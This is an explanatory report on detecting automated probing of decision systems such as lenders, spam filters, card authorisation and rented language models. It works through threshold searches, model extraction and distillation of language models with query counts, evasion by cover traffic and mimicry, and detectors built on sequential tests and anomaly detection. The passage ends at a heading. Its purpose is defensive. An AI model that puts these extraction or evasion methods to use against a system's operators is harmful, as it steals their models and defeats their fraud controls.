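# Detecting automated probing of decision systems from sequences of queries

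## What is automated probing, and how many queries does it take?

Automated probing means sending a computer system many systematically varied requests to learn from the pattern of answers how the system makes decisions. The targets are decision systems, which are software that takes inputs describing a request and returns a decision, a score or a price. Banks use them to assess loan applications, insurers to quote prices, card networks to approve or decline payments, and mail providers to block spam. A language model that a company rents out over the internet also counts, since it takes a prompt and returns text or a refusal. Each request to such a system is a query, whether it is a loan application, a card authorisation or a prompt.

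A single query almost never reveals probing. Honest people also apply again after a refusal, ask for several insurance quotes and mistype card numbers. Probers differ in their purpose, which the system's operator cannot observe and has to infer from how successive queries relate to each other and from the behaviour around them. Intrusion detection (the search for attackers in computer networks), fraud analytics and machine-learning security have each produced methods for this. The amount of evidence available to those methods depends on how many queries the prober must send, which ranges from none to many millions.

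### Four things a prober may want

The simplest aim of probing is to find a threshold, such as the income above which a lender approves a given loan. A threshold is one point on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the system's answer changes.

Other probers look for an input that the system will wrongly accept. They start with something the system rejects, such as a spam message or a loan application from a borrower who does not intend to repay, and try to find the smallest change that gets it accepted. They don't care where the rest of the decision boundary lies.

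A more ambitious prober tries to build a working copy of the whole model from its answers to many queries, which is usually called model extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) states the task formally. The attacker collects N pairs of a prompt x and the target's output M(x), within a query budget B, and then fits the copy M′ that minimizes the total discrepancy between M′(x) and M(x) over those pairs. When the copy is a language model trained on another's outputs, people call this distillation. AI companies also commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

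The remaining aim is to check stolen credentials. The prober has a list of card numbers, passwords or identities and uses the system's answers to find out which still work. Trying many values this way is enumeration, and fraud teams call it card testing when the values are card numbers.

One of these aims can lead to another. Someone who has copied a spam filter or fraud model can privately test inputs meant to fool the original. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists this as one motive for extraction, along with avoiding the fee for each query and learning about the model's training data.

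### Two logs from an online lender

Suppose an online lender uses a form with ten fields: income, loan amount, repayment period, purpose, type of employment, time in current job, housing cost, other debts, age and postcode. A program returns "approved" or "refused" within seconds. For a loan of 12,000 and one particular set of answers in the other eight fields, the program approves anyone who declares an income of 37,300 or more. The lender does not publish that figure.

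The table compares the log of a prober looking for the income cutoff with the log of an honest applicant with different circumstances. The prober changes only the income. The "gap" is the difference between the highest income refused so far and the lowest approved.

| Query | Prober: time | Prober: income | Answer | Gap | Applicant: time | Applicant: income | Applicant: loan | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
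| 1 | 02:10:00 | 30,000 | refused | – | Mon 19:04 | 34,000 | 12,000 | refused |
| 2 | 02:10:20 | 40,000 | approved | 10,000 | Mon 19:11 | 34,600 | 12,000 | refused |
| 3 | 02:10:40 | 35,000 | refused | 5,000 | Tue 12:30 | 34,600 | 9,000 | approved |
| 4 | 02:11:00 | 37,500 | approved | 2,500 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 02:11:20 | 36,250 | refused | 1,250 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | 02:11:40 | 36,875 | refused | 625 | – | – | – | – |
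| 7 | 02:12:00 | 37,188 | refused | 312 | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | 02:12:20 | 37,344 | approved | 156 | – | – | – | – |
| 9 | 02:12:40 | 37,266 | refused | 78 | – | – | – | – |

Two queries establish a range of 10,000 that must contain the threshold. Each further query tests the midpoint of the remaining range, and either answer rules out half of it. Seven halvings reduce the range to 10,000/2⁷, or about 78. In general, narrowing a range R to a width w takes log₂(R/w) halvings, rounded up. For R = 10,000 and w = 100, the logarithm is 6.64, which rounds up to seven. Searching upward through the same range in steps of 100 could take 99 queries.

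The logarithmic growth in queries is bad for the lender. Three more halvings would bring the gap under 10, and a starting range a hundred times as wide would add only seven queries to the original seven. A limit on how often one person may apply therefore has to be very strict to reduce this prober's precision much, and a limit of, say, five applications would also stop some people who are merely fixing mistakes.

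The honest applicant first left out a yearly bonus of 600, then added it, and came back the next day to ask for less money. This log shares some of the features that make the prober's log suspicious, since one person sends two or three nearly identical applications and changes only one field at a time. Taken alone, the prober's first three queries would be hard to tell from those of a nervous borrower who had misread the form.

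### The evidence in a sequence

The clearest evidence of probing is that the queries resemble each other. The prober's nine applications agree in nine fields out of ten because, if two fields changed at once, the prober couldn't tell which one affected the answer. Attacks on image classifiers also require similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies attackers who alter a picture little by little until a classifier mislabels it. Each step is small, and between steps the attacker must query slightly altered versions of the current picture to find the direction of the classifier's decision boundary, so successive queries are close together.

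The order and timing of queries are also evidence of probing. An income that goes up, down and up again, each time by half the previous amount, follows a pattern that no change in a person's circumstances would produce, and intervals of exactly twenty seconds at two in the morning suggest a script. Behavior after an approval matters too. The applicant stopped once the lender approved the loan, while the prober continued after each of three approvals and took up none of them.

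How often the decision flips is another clue. Someone who always asks about the middle of the remaining range, without knowing where in it the threshold lies, is equally likely to get either answer, so the decision should change about half the time. In the log above it changes six times in nine queries. Ordinary customers mostly sit well inside one region and get the same answer repeatedly. With only three queries, though, as in the applicant's case, a flip rate means very little.

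All of this assumes the lender knows the nine queries belong together. If they came from nine accounts, the lender would also need evidence linking the accounts, such as a shared device, network address or bank card. In one of the distillation campaigns Anthropic described, the links were identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Using such evidence requires a stateful detector, which stores earlier queries and assesses each new one in relation to them. Its window is the group of queries it assesses together, such as the last fifty or the last hour's. Its reference traffic is the set of past queries that it treats as honest and uses to define what is normal. An adaptive attacker knows or infers how the detector works and changes behaviour accordingly, for instance by mixing the probing queries with ordinary-looking ones, known as cover traffic.

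### How to score a detector

A detector's detection rate, d, is the share of probing cases that raise an alarm, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest cases that raise one. To know how far to trust an alarm, the lender also needs the base rate, b, which is the share of all cases that are probing. The share of alarms that are correct is then db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Suppose 10,000 accounts apply in a month and ten of them are probing, so b is 0.1%. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% per account catches nine of the ten. It also flags about 100 honest customers, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts is probing.

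A false-positive rate can't be compared with another unless its unit (query, window or account) is stated. Chen and colleagues set their image detector so that 0.1% of honest queries would raise an alarm. That is a tenth of the 1% per account in the example above, but a business customer who sends 1,000 honest queries can expect one false alarm on average. If the alarms were independent, about 63% of such customers would have at least one.

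### Query counts in published work

Threshold searches also take few queries on real services. In 2016 Amazon's prediction service by default divided each numeric input into bands and gave each band its own weight, so copying a model accurately required finding the edges of the bands. Tramèr and colleagues found them by searching each input for the points where the output changed. For a small model with two inputs, the searches and the copying together took 278 queries and 28 seconds, and cost three cents.

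Finding a false input can take far more queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were the first to formalize the problem, and they tested it on spam filters. They trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Each filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a cut-off. The simulated spammer started with one blocked message and one that got through, and could query the filter with any altered message. The spammer's goal was to get the spam past the filter by changing as few words as possible.

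With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. The longest run took almost 6.5 million. Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words lowered the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. The disguise was only slightly worse, with 34 changed words instead of 23 on one filter and 12 instead of 10 on the other. Most runs came within 17% of the smallest possible change. The medians exclude runs in which the search never found a starting point, which were 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other.

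The gap between seven queries and 261,000 is due in good part to the kind of input. A word is either in a message or not, so there is no range to halve. Changing one word usually leaves the answer the same, and its effect shows up only in combination with other changes. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no inputs, even deciding whether a given input can ever affect the answer is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also showed that with numeric inputs, the number of queries for each input grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. A loan form is mostly numeric, so the lender is nearer the low end of that range. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and made little effort to save queries, so fewer may be enough.

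Copying depends heavily on how much the system gives away with each answer. Tramèr and colleagues worked out the case of logistic regression, a very common type of scoring model. It multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant β to get a total t, and returns the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Anyone who receives that probability can undo the last step and recover t, which gives one linear equation in the d weights and β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent queries settle them all. If the lender used such a model on ten purely numeric fields and printed the exact probability beside each decision, eleven applications would reveal its entire formula. (Fields with categories push the number up, because the model treats each category as an input of its own.)

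Each query reveals far less if the system returns only the decision. The table gives average query counts from the same study. For decision trees, which sort an applicant through a series of yes-or-no tests, it gives the lowest and highest counts among eight models.

| Type of model | Queries when the system returns scores | Queries when it returns only the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two outcomes | 41 | 827 to 2,050, depending on the method |
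| Logistic regression, several outcomes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |
| Decision tree | 1,150 to 29,609 | not tested |

When the systems returned scores, the two-outcome copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When they returned only decisions, copies made with the 827-query method agreed on more than 99% of inputs, and the neural-network copies agreed on 98% to 99%.

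The lowest decision-tree figure comes from the test in this work that most resembles an attack on a lender's system. Tramèr and colleagues trained a tree with 26 end points on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants. They hosted it on the prediction service BigML, with its workings hidden from other users, and copied it exactly from a second account. This took 1,150 queries, or 1,722 if the attacker had to fill in every field. A tree with 49 end points that returned a number, as a price quote does, took 1,788. On Amazon's service, copying two logistic models took 650 and 1,485 queries and cost seven and fifteen cents. In both case studies, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, in their own accounts. The services were real, but no lender was involved, and nobody checked identities or investigated why one customer had sent a thousand applications.

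Explanations can reduce the number of queries further. Some systems give a counterfactual explanation with a refusal, stating what change would have reversed the decision. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, reports a proof that a single pair of such explanations, one for the original input and one for the altered input, is enough to copy a linear model exactly. The lender in the example would reveal in one sentence ("you would have qualified with an income of 37,300") what the prober needed nine applications to find.

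The survey's query counts for other kinds of model vary widely. On tabular data, the kind found in loan files, one attack used 100 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original about 70% of the time. An attack on text classifiers needed 859 queries for 97% agreement. Attacks on image classifiers mostly used between a few thousand and several million queries. The highest query counts in the table, between 5 and 30 million, came from attacks that generated artificial images because the attacker had no suitable real ones.

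Large counts like these should be compared with what an attacker could actually send. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate model stealing, separates the number of queries a method requires from the query budget, which is how many the attacker's circumstances allow. An attack is practical only if the number fits within the budget, and the study concludes that attacks on complex tasks without any real data do not yet look like a practical threat. A spammer with a free test mailbox might well send 119,000 messages, but nobody can file that many loan applications in one name. A threshold search fits within almost any budget a lender would set for honest customers, so it is harder to detect, even though it extracts the least information about the model.

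There is no fixed number of queries at which a copy of a language model is complete, because each additional answer is more training material and improves the copy by degrees. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of six extraction methods, gives all six the same query budget, then varies the budget for four of them to track how capability, similarity to the original and output quality change as queries accumulate. A useful number of queries is cheap. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, cost $173.28, or less than two cents each. Real campaigns have used far more, from 150,000 exchanges in the smallest that Anthropic described in February 2026 to the 151 million that it attributed to Alibaba between May and July, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts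 Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These totals don't establish how many queries a good copy needs, because they only record how many the operators managed to send.

Testing stolen credentials takes one query per candidate, because each result gives no information about the others. A list of 5,000 card numbers therefore takes 5,000 queries, however simple or complicated the system that checks them. Neither repeatedly halving the search range nor having a better model of how the system decides reduces this number. The prober can use fewer queries only by starting with a better list.

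### When there is no sequence to watch

Some copying attacks already produce queries with little order for a detector to use. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression can use random inputs chosen in advance and sent in a single batch. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the log contains nothing like the halving steps in the lender example. However, loan applications with random figures in ten fields would look very odd.

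Chen and colleagues divide attacks on image classifiers into query-based attacks, which make a sequence of queries to the target, and zero-query attacks, which work entirely offline. In a zero-query attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on the same task, finds an input that fools it, and then submits that input to the real system. This often works because an input that fools one model tends to fool another trained for the same purpose, even on different data, a property called transferability. Chen and colleagues call the method surprisingly effective, though not certain to work, and accept that monitoring the sequence of queries "by definition" cannot detect it. They propose pairing the monitor with a separate defence that trains the classifier to withstand transferred inputs.

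Building the substitute sometimes takes queries too. If the attacker builds it from the target's answers, a detector may be able to catch the sequence of queries used for copying. One such attack in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues used 6,400 queries to build its substitute, after which 96% to 97% of the inputs prepared on the substitute also fooled the target. If the attacker can train the substitute on public data or on another company's system, the target receives only the final input.

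A fraudster could do the same to the lender by tuning a false application against a home-made scoring model and then applying once. The application would look like any new customer's first query. How often this would work is uncertain, because the evidence for transferability here comes from image classifiers, which all learn to recognise the same objects, whereas two lenders may well weigh the same borrower differently. A fraudster whose first attempt failed would have to adjust the application and apply again, which would give the lender a sequence to examine.

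## How do intrusion-detection methods recognise an abnormal sequence?

A log of repeated applications helps only if the lender can tell a prober's sequence from an honest customer's. Starting in the 1990s, intrusion-detection researchers worked on this problem for programs, computer users and network connections instead of loan applicants. They tried listing the short patterns that occur in normal activity, building a profile of each user, and adding up evidence one event at a time until it justified an alarm. None of the experiments below involved credit or payment decisions, so the lender's numbers in this section are worked examples.

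### Listing the short patterns of a healthy program

A running program has to ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and each such request is called a system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed using the order of these calls to detect break-ins. The complete list of calls differs almost every time a complex program runs, but the order within short stretches hardly varies, because the program's code stays the same. An intruder who makes the program do something outside its normal work will probably disturb that order.

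The method begins with records of normal runs. Suppose a healthy run consists of these eight calls (what each one does is unimportant here):

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

A window of four calls slides along the list, and a table records which calls have followed which, and at what distance.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
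| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

If a later run has "open" instead of "mmap" in fourth place, four of its pairs are missing from the table: "open" three places after "open", "open" two places after "read", "open" directly after "open", and "getrlimit" two places after "open". The run contains 18 pairs, since each of the first five calls is paired with the three calls after it, the sixth with two and the seventh with one. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/18, or about 22%. A single changed call affects several pairs, which makes small disturbances easier to notice.

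Forrest and colleagues tested this method on the Unix mail program sendmail by sending it 112 varied messages, which produced more than 1.5 million calls. With a window of six, the record contained only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatches on 5% to 32% of their pairs. Successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches on only 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault that bounced mail in a loop gave 1.8%, more than some of the attacks, so a high mismatch rate alone was not proof of an attack. They set no alarm threshold and measured no false-positive rate.

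*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested the idea on several programs, mostly with records of everyday use, and compared four models of normal behaviour. The simplest stored the sequences of six calls seen in normal use and counted any other sequence as a mismatch. A variant also counted very rare stored sequences as mismatches. A program called RIPPER learned rules that predict the last call of a sequence from the earlier ones. The most elaborate, a hidden Markov model, assumes that the program moves between unobserved states, each of which makes some calls more likely than others. For all but the hidden Markov model, the alarm depended on how many of the last 20 sequences were mismatches, because the mismatches from an intrusion tend to come in clusters.

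With suitable thresholds, the plain list, its variant that treats rare sequences as suspicious, and the hidden Markov model each detected 96.9% of the intrusions, averaged over the programs, and RIPPER detected 95.3%. The hidden Markov model had the best accuracy overall, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the others. False positives differed more between programs than between models, except that the variant consistently produced more. A few sequences make up most of a normal record, so many harmless ones are rare by comparison. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to record mattered more than the choice of model.

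The false-positive rate was measured per sequence, and one run of a program often contains about a thousand sequences. A rate of 0.1%, which sounds low, would therefore mean roughly one false alarm in every run.

### Why the length of the window matters

A window of six calls became standard for this method because shorter windows missed some attacks in the original data. Tan and Maxion explained why in *Why 6?* (2002), using the idea of a minimal foreign sequence, which never occurs in the normal record although all its shorter parts do. A list of normal sequences can reveal a minimal foreign sequence only if the window is at least as long as that sequence, because a shorter window shows only parts that also occur in the normal record.

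Tan and Maxion tested this by inserting foreign sequences of two to nine events into artificial data and trying windows of two to fifteen. The list method missed every inserted sequence that was longer than its window. A Markov detector, which estimates how probable each event is given the ones just before it, found them all, even with short windows, because the inserted sequences had parts that were rare in the normal data. In the original attack records, every attack on sendmail that they listed contained a foreign sequence of length two, except one whose shortest was six calls long, and that single record accounted for the "magic number". Tan and Maxion added that they could not be sure the attack had caused that sequence, since it might have been normal behaviour missing from the training data.

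The same thing can happen at the lender. Suppose it describes each application only by whether the applicant raised or lowered the declared income since the previous one. The prober in the earlier log produces up, down, up, down, up, up, up, down. Suppose also that honest customers have produced every possible pair of moves, but never up, down, up. A window of two moves then never raises an alarm on the prober's log, however long the log gets. A window of three moves raises an alarm at the fourth application, when the prober has narrowed the threshold to a range of 2,500.

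Choosing a very long window doesn't solve the problem. Tan and Maxion say that a window longer than necessary only uses more computing power, but that assumes the record of normal behaviour is complete enough to contain the longer sequences. Warrender and colleagues needed much more training data for sequences of ten calls than for sequences of six. A program makes thousands of calls in one run, but most loan applicants send only one or two applications, so the lender would have few honest sequences of even four moves to compare with. The lender also can't work out the right length from honest traffic alone, because foreign sequences are by definition ones it has not yet seen.

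### Profiles of individual users

Lists of system calls describe only how programs behave. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who simply used someone else's account, because every program would then behave normally. Catching such a masquerader requires detecting a change of user.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, set up the best-known experiment on this. They collected the first 15,000 commands that each of about 70 Unix users ran, keeping only the command names for privacy. They chose 50 users at random as targets and treated each target's first 5,000 commands as reference traffic. They divided the remaining 10,000 into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the 20 other users at random points. The detectors' designers didn't know where those blocks were.

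This test was deliberately hard because the masqueraders were ordinary people doing ordinary work. No single command was suspicious, so only the combination of commands could reveal them. Detecting them is therefore closer to the lender's problem than detecting an attack that breaks a program.

The table shows results on the same data for the six methods and for two versions of a later method from *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002). All rates are per block of 100 commands.

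| Method | What it compares | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, with updating | How often each command occurs, for this user and for others | 61.5% | 1.3% |
| Uniqueness | Use of commands that few other people use | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| IPAM | Whether the next command is among the four most expected | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Hybrid Markov | Longer chains of commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
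| Sequence-match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Naive Bayes, no updating | As above, with a fixed profile | 66.2% | 4.6% |
| Compression | How well the block compresses alongside the user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 69.3% | 6.7% |

Schonlau and colleagues asked the designers of four of these methods (uniqueness, compression and the two Markov methods) to aim for a false-positive rate of 1%, but none achieved it. When the thresholds were later adjusted to give every method a rate of exactly 1%, the methods caught 15% to 30% of masqueraders within their first 100 commands. After 1,000 commands they had still caught only 40% to 50%, except for compression, which caught fewer.

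Maxion and Townsend's naive Bayes method estimates the probability that a user types a given command as (n + 0.01) / (N + 0.01A), where n is the number of times the user typed it in the past, N is the length of the user's history and A is the number of different commands. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the commands in a block, does the same with probabilities estimated from other users, and compares the two products. Adding 0.01 gives a never-used command a probability of about two in a million, because a probability of zero would make the whole product zero. If a command makes up 10% of this user's history and 2% of everyone else's, each occurrence multiplies the odds that this user typed the block by five. One command is weak evidence, but a hundred together may be strong evidence. The calculation ignores the order of the commands.

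To investigate the errors, Maxion and Townsend tested each of the 50 users as a masquerader against all the others. The most successful masquerader went undetected in 67% of blocks, while the least successful was detected in every block. Many people's accounts produced the same repeated strings of commands, perhaps from shared scripts, and the share of such strings in a user's data explained 52% of the variation in success. Users whose habits were close to the average were the easiest to impersonate. Most false alarms came from people whose habits had changed since the profile was made, and four users accounted for 60% of them.

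A profile of this kind would be of little use for loan applicants, because it needs a long history, here 5,000 commands, and a borrower who applies three times doesn't have one. Cardholders have longer histories, and so do companies that send a language model thousands of prompts a day. Even for them, a profile can only detect a change in behaviour. If a prober opens an account for the purpose, the profile will record probing as normal. Updating the profile to keep up with honest customers is also risky, because, as Warrender and colleagues warned, an intruder could slowly train a continually updated system to accept intrusive behaviour.

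### Adding up evidence one query at a time

The lender would like to decide as soon as the evidence allows, without waiting for a block to fill up. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, provided the standard method. It needs a model of the prober as well as of the honest customer. Suppose that some event, such as a near-repeat of an earlier application, occurs with probability p₀ in honest queries and p₁ in probing queries. After each query the test updates a ratio:

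Λ = product over all queries of P(what happened | probing) / P(what happened | honest)

If Λ reaches an upper threshold A, the test raises an alarm. If it falls to a lower threshold B, the test accepts the customer as honest. In between, it waits for another query. For a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, Wald's thresholds are A = d/f and B = (1 − d)/(1 − f).

The upper threshold A limits false positives because any sequence that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable from a prober as from an honest customer. Summing the probabilities of these sequences shows that the detection rate is at least A times the false-positive rate. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 1, setting A = d/f keeps the actual false-positive rate to at most f/d, which is barely above f when d is close to 1. The lower threshold follows in the same way.

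Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, applied the test to port scanners, who try one network address after another in search of servers to attack. Most of their attempts fail because they don't know which addresses have a working server, while honest visitors usually do. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of honest visitors' first connections to an address succeed, but only 20% of scanners' do. Each failure then multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each success divides it by 4. With d = 99% and f = 1%, the upper threshold is 99. Three failures in a row raise the ratio to 64 and a fourth raises it to 256, which triggers an alarm.

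Jung and colleagues ran the sequential test on a day of connection records from each of two research laboratories. They left out computers that had contacted fewer than four addresses, since the test could not reach a decision about them. Both laboratories already used a network monitor called Bro, which flagged a remote computer after it had tried 20 different addresses. The sequential test flagged all 129 scanners that Bro had found, after just over four addresses on average. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers (1.2%) at the larger laboratory and none of 96 at the smaller one. Of the 33, 29 were web crawlers or proxies, which relay other people's requests.

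Two features of the experiment make the result look better. Nobody had a full list of the real scanners, so Jung and colleagues sorted the computers that Bro had not flagged partly by the percentage of addresses at which they failed to connect, which is nearly what the test measures. They called their own argument "nearly circular". Also, about 83% of the computers judged at the larger laboratory were hostile or suspect by this classification, which is why 99.8% of the alarms there were correct. At a base rate as low as in the lender's example, most alarms would have been false.

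### Wald's test at the lender

Suppose a lender counts an application as a near-repeat if it matches an earlier one from the same account in almost every field, and that near-repeats make up 5% of honest queries and 30% of probing queries. A near-repeat multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and any other application multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the lender wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account and a miss rate of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.001 = 990.

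Wald's formula gives the average number of queries that a prober can send before the test ends:

N ≈ [d·ln(d/f) + (1 − d)·ln((1 − d)/(1 − f))] / [p₁·ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁)·ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

The numerator, 6.78, is the average logarithm of the ratio at the end of the test. The denominator, 0.324, is the average amount that each of the prober's queries adds to that logarithm. Dividing them gives about 21 queries. The true average is a little higher, because the last near-repeat usually carries the ratio past the threshold and the formula ignores the excess.

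The threshold search needed only seven halvings, after two queries to find the range. If every query advances the search while only 30% of them look like near-repeats, the prober will usually finish long before the test does. The chance of an alarm within seven such queries is about 3%. Even if the lender accepted ten times as many false positives and ten times as many misses, the test would still need about 12 queries on average. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer queries on average, so the lender can't reduce this number by analysing the same evidence more cleverly. The number grows as the prober's rate of near-repeats approaches that of honest users.

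The careless prober in the earlier log would do much worse. Every application after the first was a near-repeat, and four near-repeats multiply the ratio by 6⁴ = 1,296, so the alarm would come at the fifth application, or at the sixth if the test also scored the first. By then the prober would know the cutoff only to within 1,250 or 625, instead of 78. How much the test protects the lender therefore depends on whether 30% is realistic, and it would be much too low for someone who runs the plain search.

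The honest applicant could also raise an alarm. Resubmitting once to add an omitted bonus and again to ask for less money gives that applicant two near-repeats and a ratio of about 36, and two more corrections would be enough. The promised false-positive rate of 0.1% assumes that each honest query has the same 5% chance of being a near-repeat, independently of the others. Real corrections come in bunches, since someone who has just misread a form is more likely to send it again. Jung and colleagues point out that such bunching brings the ratio to a threshold sooner. The lender would therefore have to measure how often honest customers make several corrections in a row, not just their average rate of near-repeats.

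A lender would also need a rule for customers whom the test has cleared. Jung and colleagues stopped examining a computer once they had decided about it, which suits a single day of records. An account at a lender or an AI company may last for years, and a customer who was honest at first may start probing later. The lender can restart the test, but each restart adds another chance of falsely flagging an honest customer.

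### Attackers who imitate normal behaviour

An adaptive attacker can try to stay within what a detector counts as normal, which security researchers call a mimicry attack. Tan and Maxion raised this possibility for detectors that use lists of system calls, and reported preliminary results in which an attack could be altered to produce either no foreign sequences or only ones too long for the detector's window. This can work because a list of calls records little besides their order, and actions with quite different purposes can produce the same order. Forrest and colleagues had already noted that an intruder who grabs a file before a program restricts access to it leaves an entirely normal sequence of calls without any disguise.

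One way to make evasion harder is to record more about each event. *On the Learning of System Call Attributes for Host-based Anomaly Detection* accepts that attackers who know the detector can evade it, but argues that checking the arguments of each call, such as which file a program opens, might expose them. This makes it harder to imitate normal behaviour but not impossible, because an attacker can try to imitate the arguments too.

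A detector is harder to evade if it relies on evidence that the attacker can't fake without giving up the purpose of the attack. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) argue that detectors based on connection outcomes remain effective against evasion for this reason, since a scanner by definition doesn't know where the servers it is looking for are. Jung and colleagues' test also counts only the first connection to each address, so a scanner can't make up for its failures by returning repeatedly to one working server. Alsaleh and van Oorschot add the complication that servers on many modern networks come and go.

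The lender's closest equivalent to a failed connection is the frequent change of decision that a halving search causes. A prober can avoid such changes only by sending applications whose outcome is nearly certain, which makes the search longer. An application that the prober is 90% sure will be refused yields on average 0.47 bits of information, compared with one bit for an application with even odds. However, honest applicants near the cutoff also get mixed decisions, so the outcome alone would be weak evidence for them, as it would be for visitors to a changing network.

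### From experiment to operation

Mimicry takes a skilled attacker, but anomaly detectors, which look for departures from normal behaviour, have also had trouble getting into everyday use for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill. Schonlau and colleagues wrote in 2001 that every commercial system they knew of searched for the patterns of known attacks, and that only some also looked for anomalies.

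Maxion and Townsend judged their detector unsuitable for operational use, although it had the best result on the masquerade data. A detector that examines a million events a day with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than a team of analysts can investigate. In the experiment, 4.6% of the blocks came from masqueraders, and about 70% of their detector's alarms were correct. If 0.1% of the blocks had come from masqueraders, about 4.5% of the alarms would have been correct.

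They also had no genuine masqueraders to learn from, because real attacks are hard to collect. Some go unnoticed and, as Schonlau and colleagues remark, many operators are reluctant to publish data showing that they were attacked. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the detection rates they measure apply only to those substitutes. Results also transfer poorly. In Warrender and colleagues' tests, the same method gave very different false-positive rates on different programs, so a lender could not assume that another lender's figures would hold for its own customers.

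The port-scan work shows that these obstacles do not always prevent detection. At the larger laboratory, about 99.5% of the computers already known to be hostile had tried only inactive addresses, and most other visitors had tried either almost all active addresses or almost all inactive ones. Because the difference was so sharp, the test needed no training data and no adjustment between sites. One of the laboratories had already been blocking scanners automatically for years, using Bro's simple count of addresses. Its staff learned of wrongly blocked visitors mainly through complaints to the help desk, and Jung and colleagues considered such errors rare. When the blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into a computer within hours, compared with days or weeks when it worked.

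The lender has nothing so clear-cut. It could estimate the 5% in the worked example from its own reference traffic, but it would have few confirmed probers for estimating the 30%. That figure also depends on how the prober searches, so a prober who learned of the test could change it.

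## How do fraud teams detect people testing their controls?

The contrast between normal use and probing is sharper for card payments than for loans, and closer to the contrast that made port scanners easy to find. When someone pays online, the shop's system sends an authorisation request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within moments. People using their own cards usually enter the details correctly, while someone guessing card details gets most of them wrong. A declined payment is therefore a sign of guessing, much as a failed connection is a sign of port scanning. Fraud teams use declined payments in methods ranging from simple counts to models that process years of payments, and researchers have tested several of these methods against fraudsters who adapt.

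### Card testing in the log

Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) distinguishes enumeration from account testing. In enumeration, criminals may vary the expiry date, security code or postcode as well as the card number. In account testing, they already have the details and make one or two small payments, often under $10, to check that the card is active before using or selling it. Testers favour online shops with weak controls, and have targeted donation pages and other sites where the payer chooses the amount. Some send the tests through a merchant account that they have opened under an invented identity, or through a real one that they have taken over.

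Suppose a charity's donation page receives these eight authorisations from one device. The letters stand for card numbers.

| No. | Time | Card | Expiry date entered | Amount | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | A | 03/28 | $1 | declined |
| 2 | 14:01 | A | 04/28 | $1 | declined |
| 3 | 14:02 | B | 03/28 | $1 | declined |
| 4 | 14:03 | B | 04/28 | $1 | approved |
| 5 | 14:04 | C | 03/28 | $1 | declined |
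| 6 | 14:05 | C | 04/28 | $1 | declined |
| 7 | 14:06 | D | 03/28 | $1 | declined |
| 8 | 14:07 | D | 04/28 | $1 | declined |

The tester has spent one dollar and learned that card B works. Testing like this is hard to catch partly because no one has lost much yet. *Fighting card enumeration fraud*, a white paper from FIS, a payment-technology company that sells fraud tools, notes that banks decline the vast majority of such attempts, so the activity often looks harmless until someone uses the confirmed cards elsewhere.

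An honest donor could get the same answers as in the first four rows by misreading the date on an old card twice and on a newer one once. But that donor would probably be giving more than a dollar, say $20.

### Velocity rules

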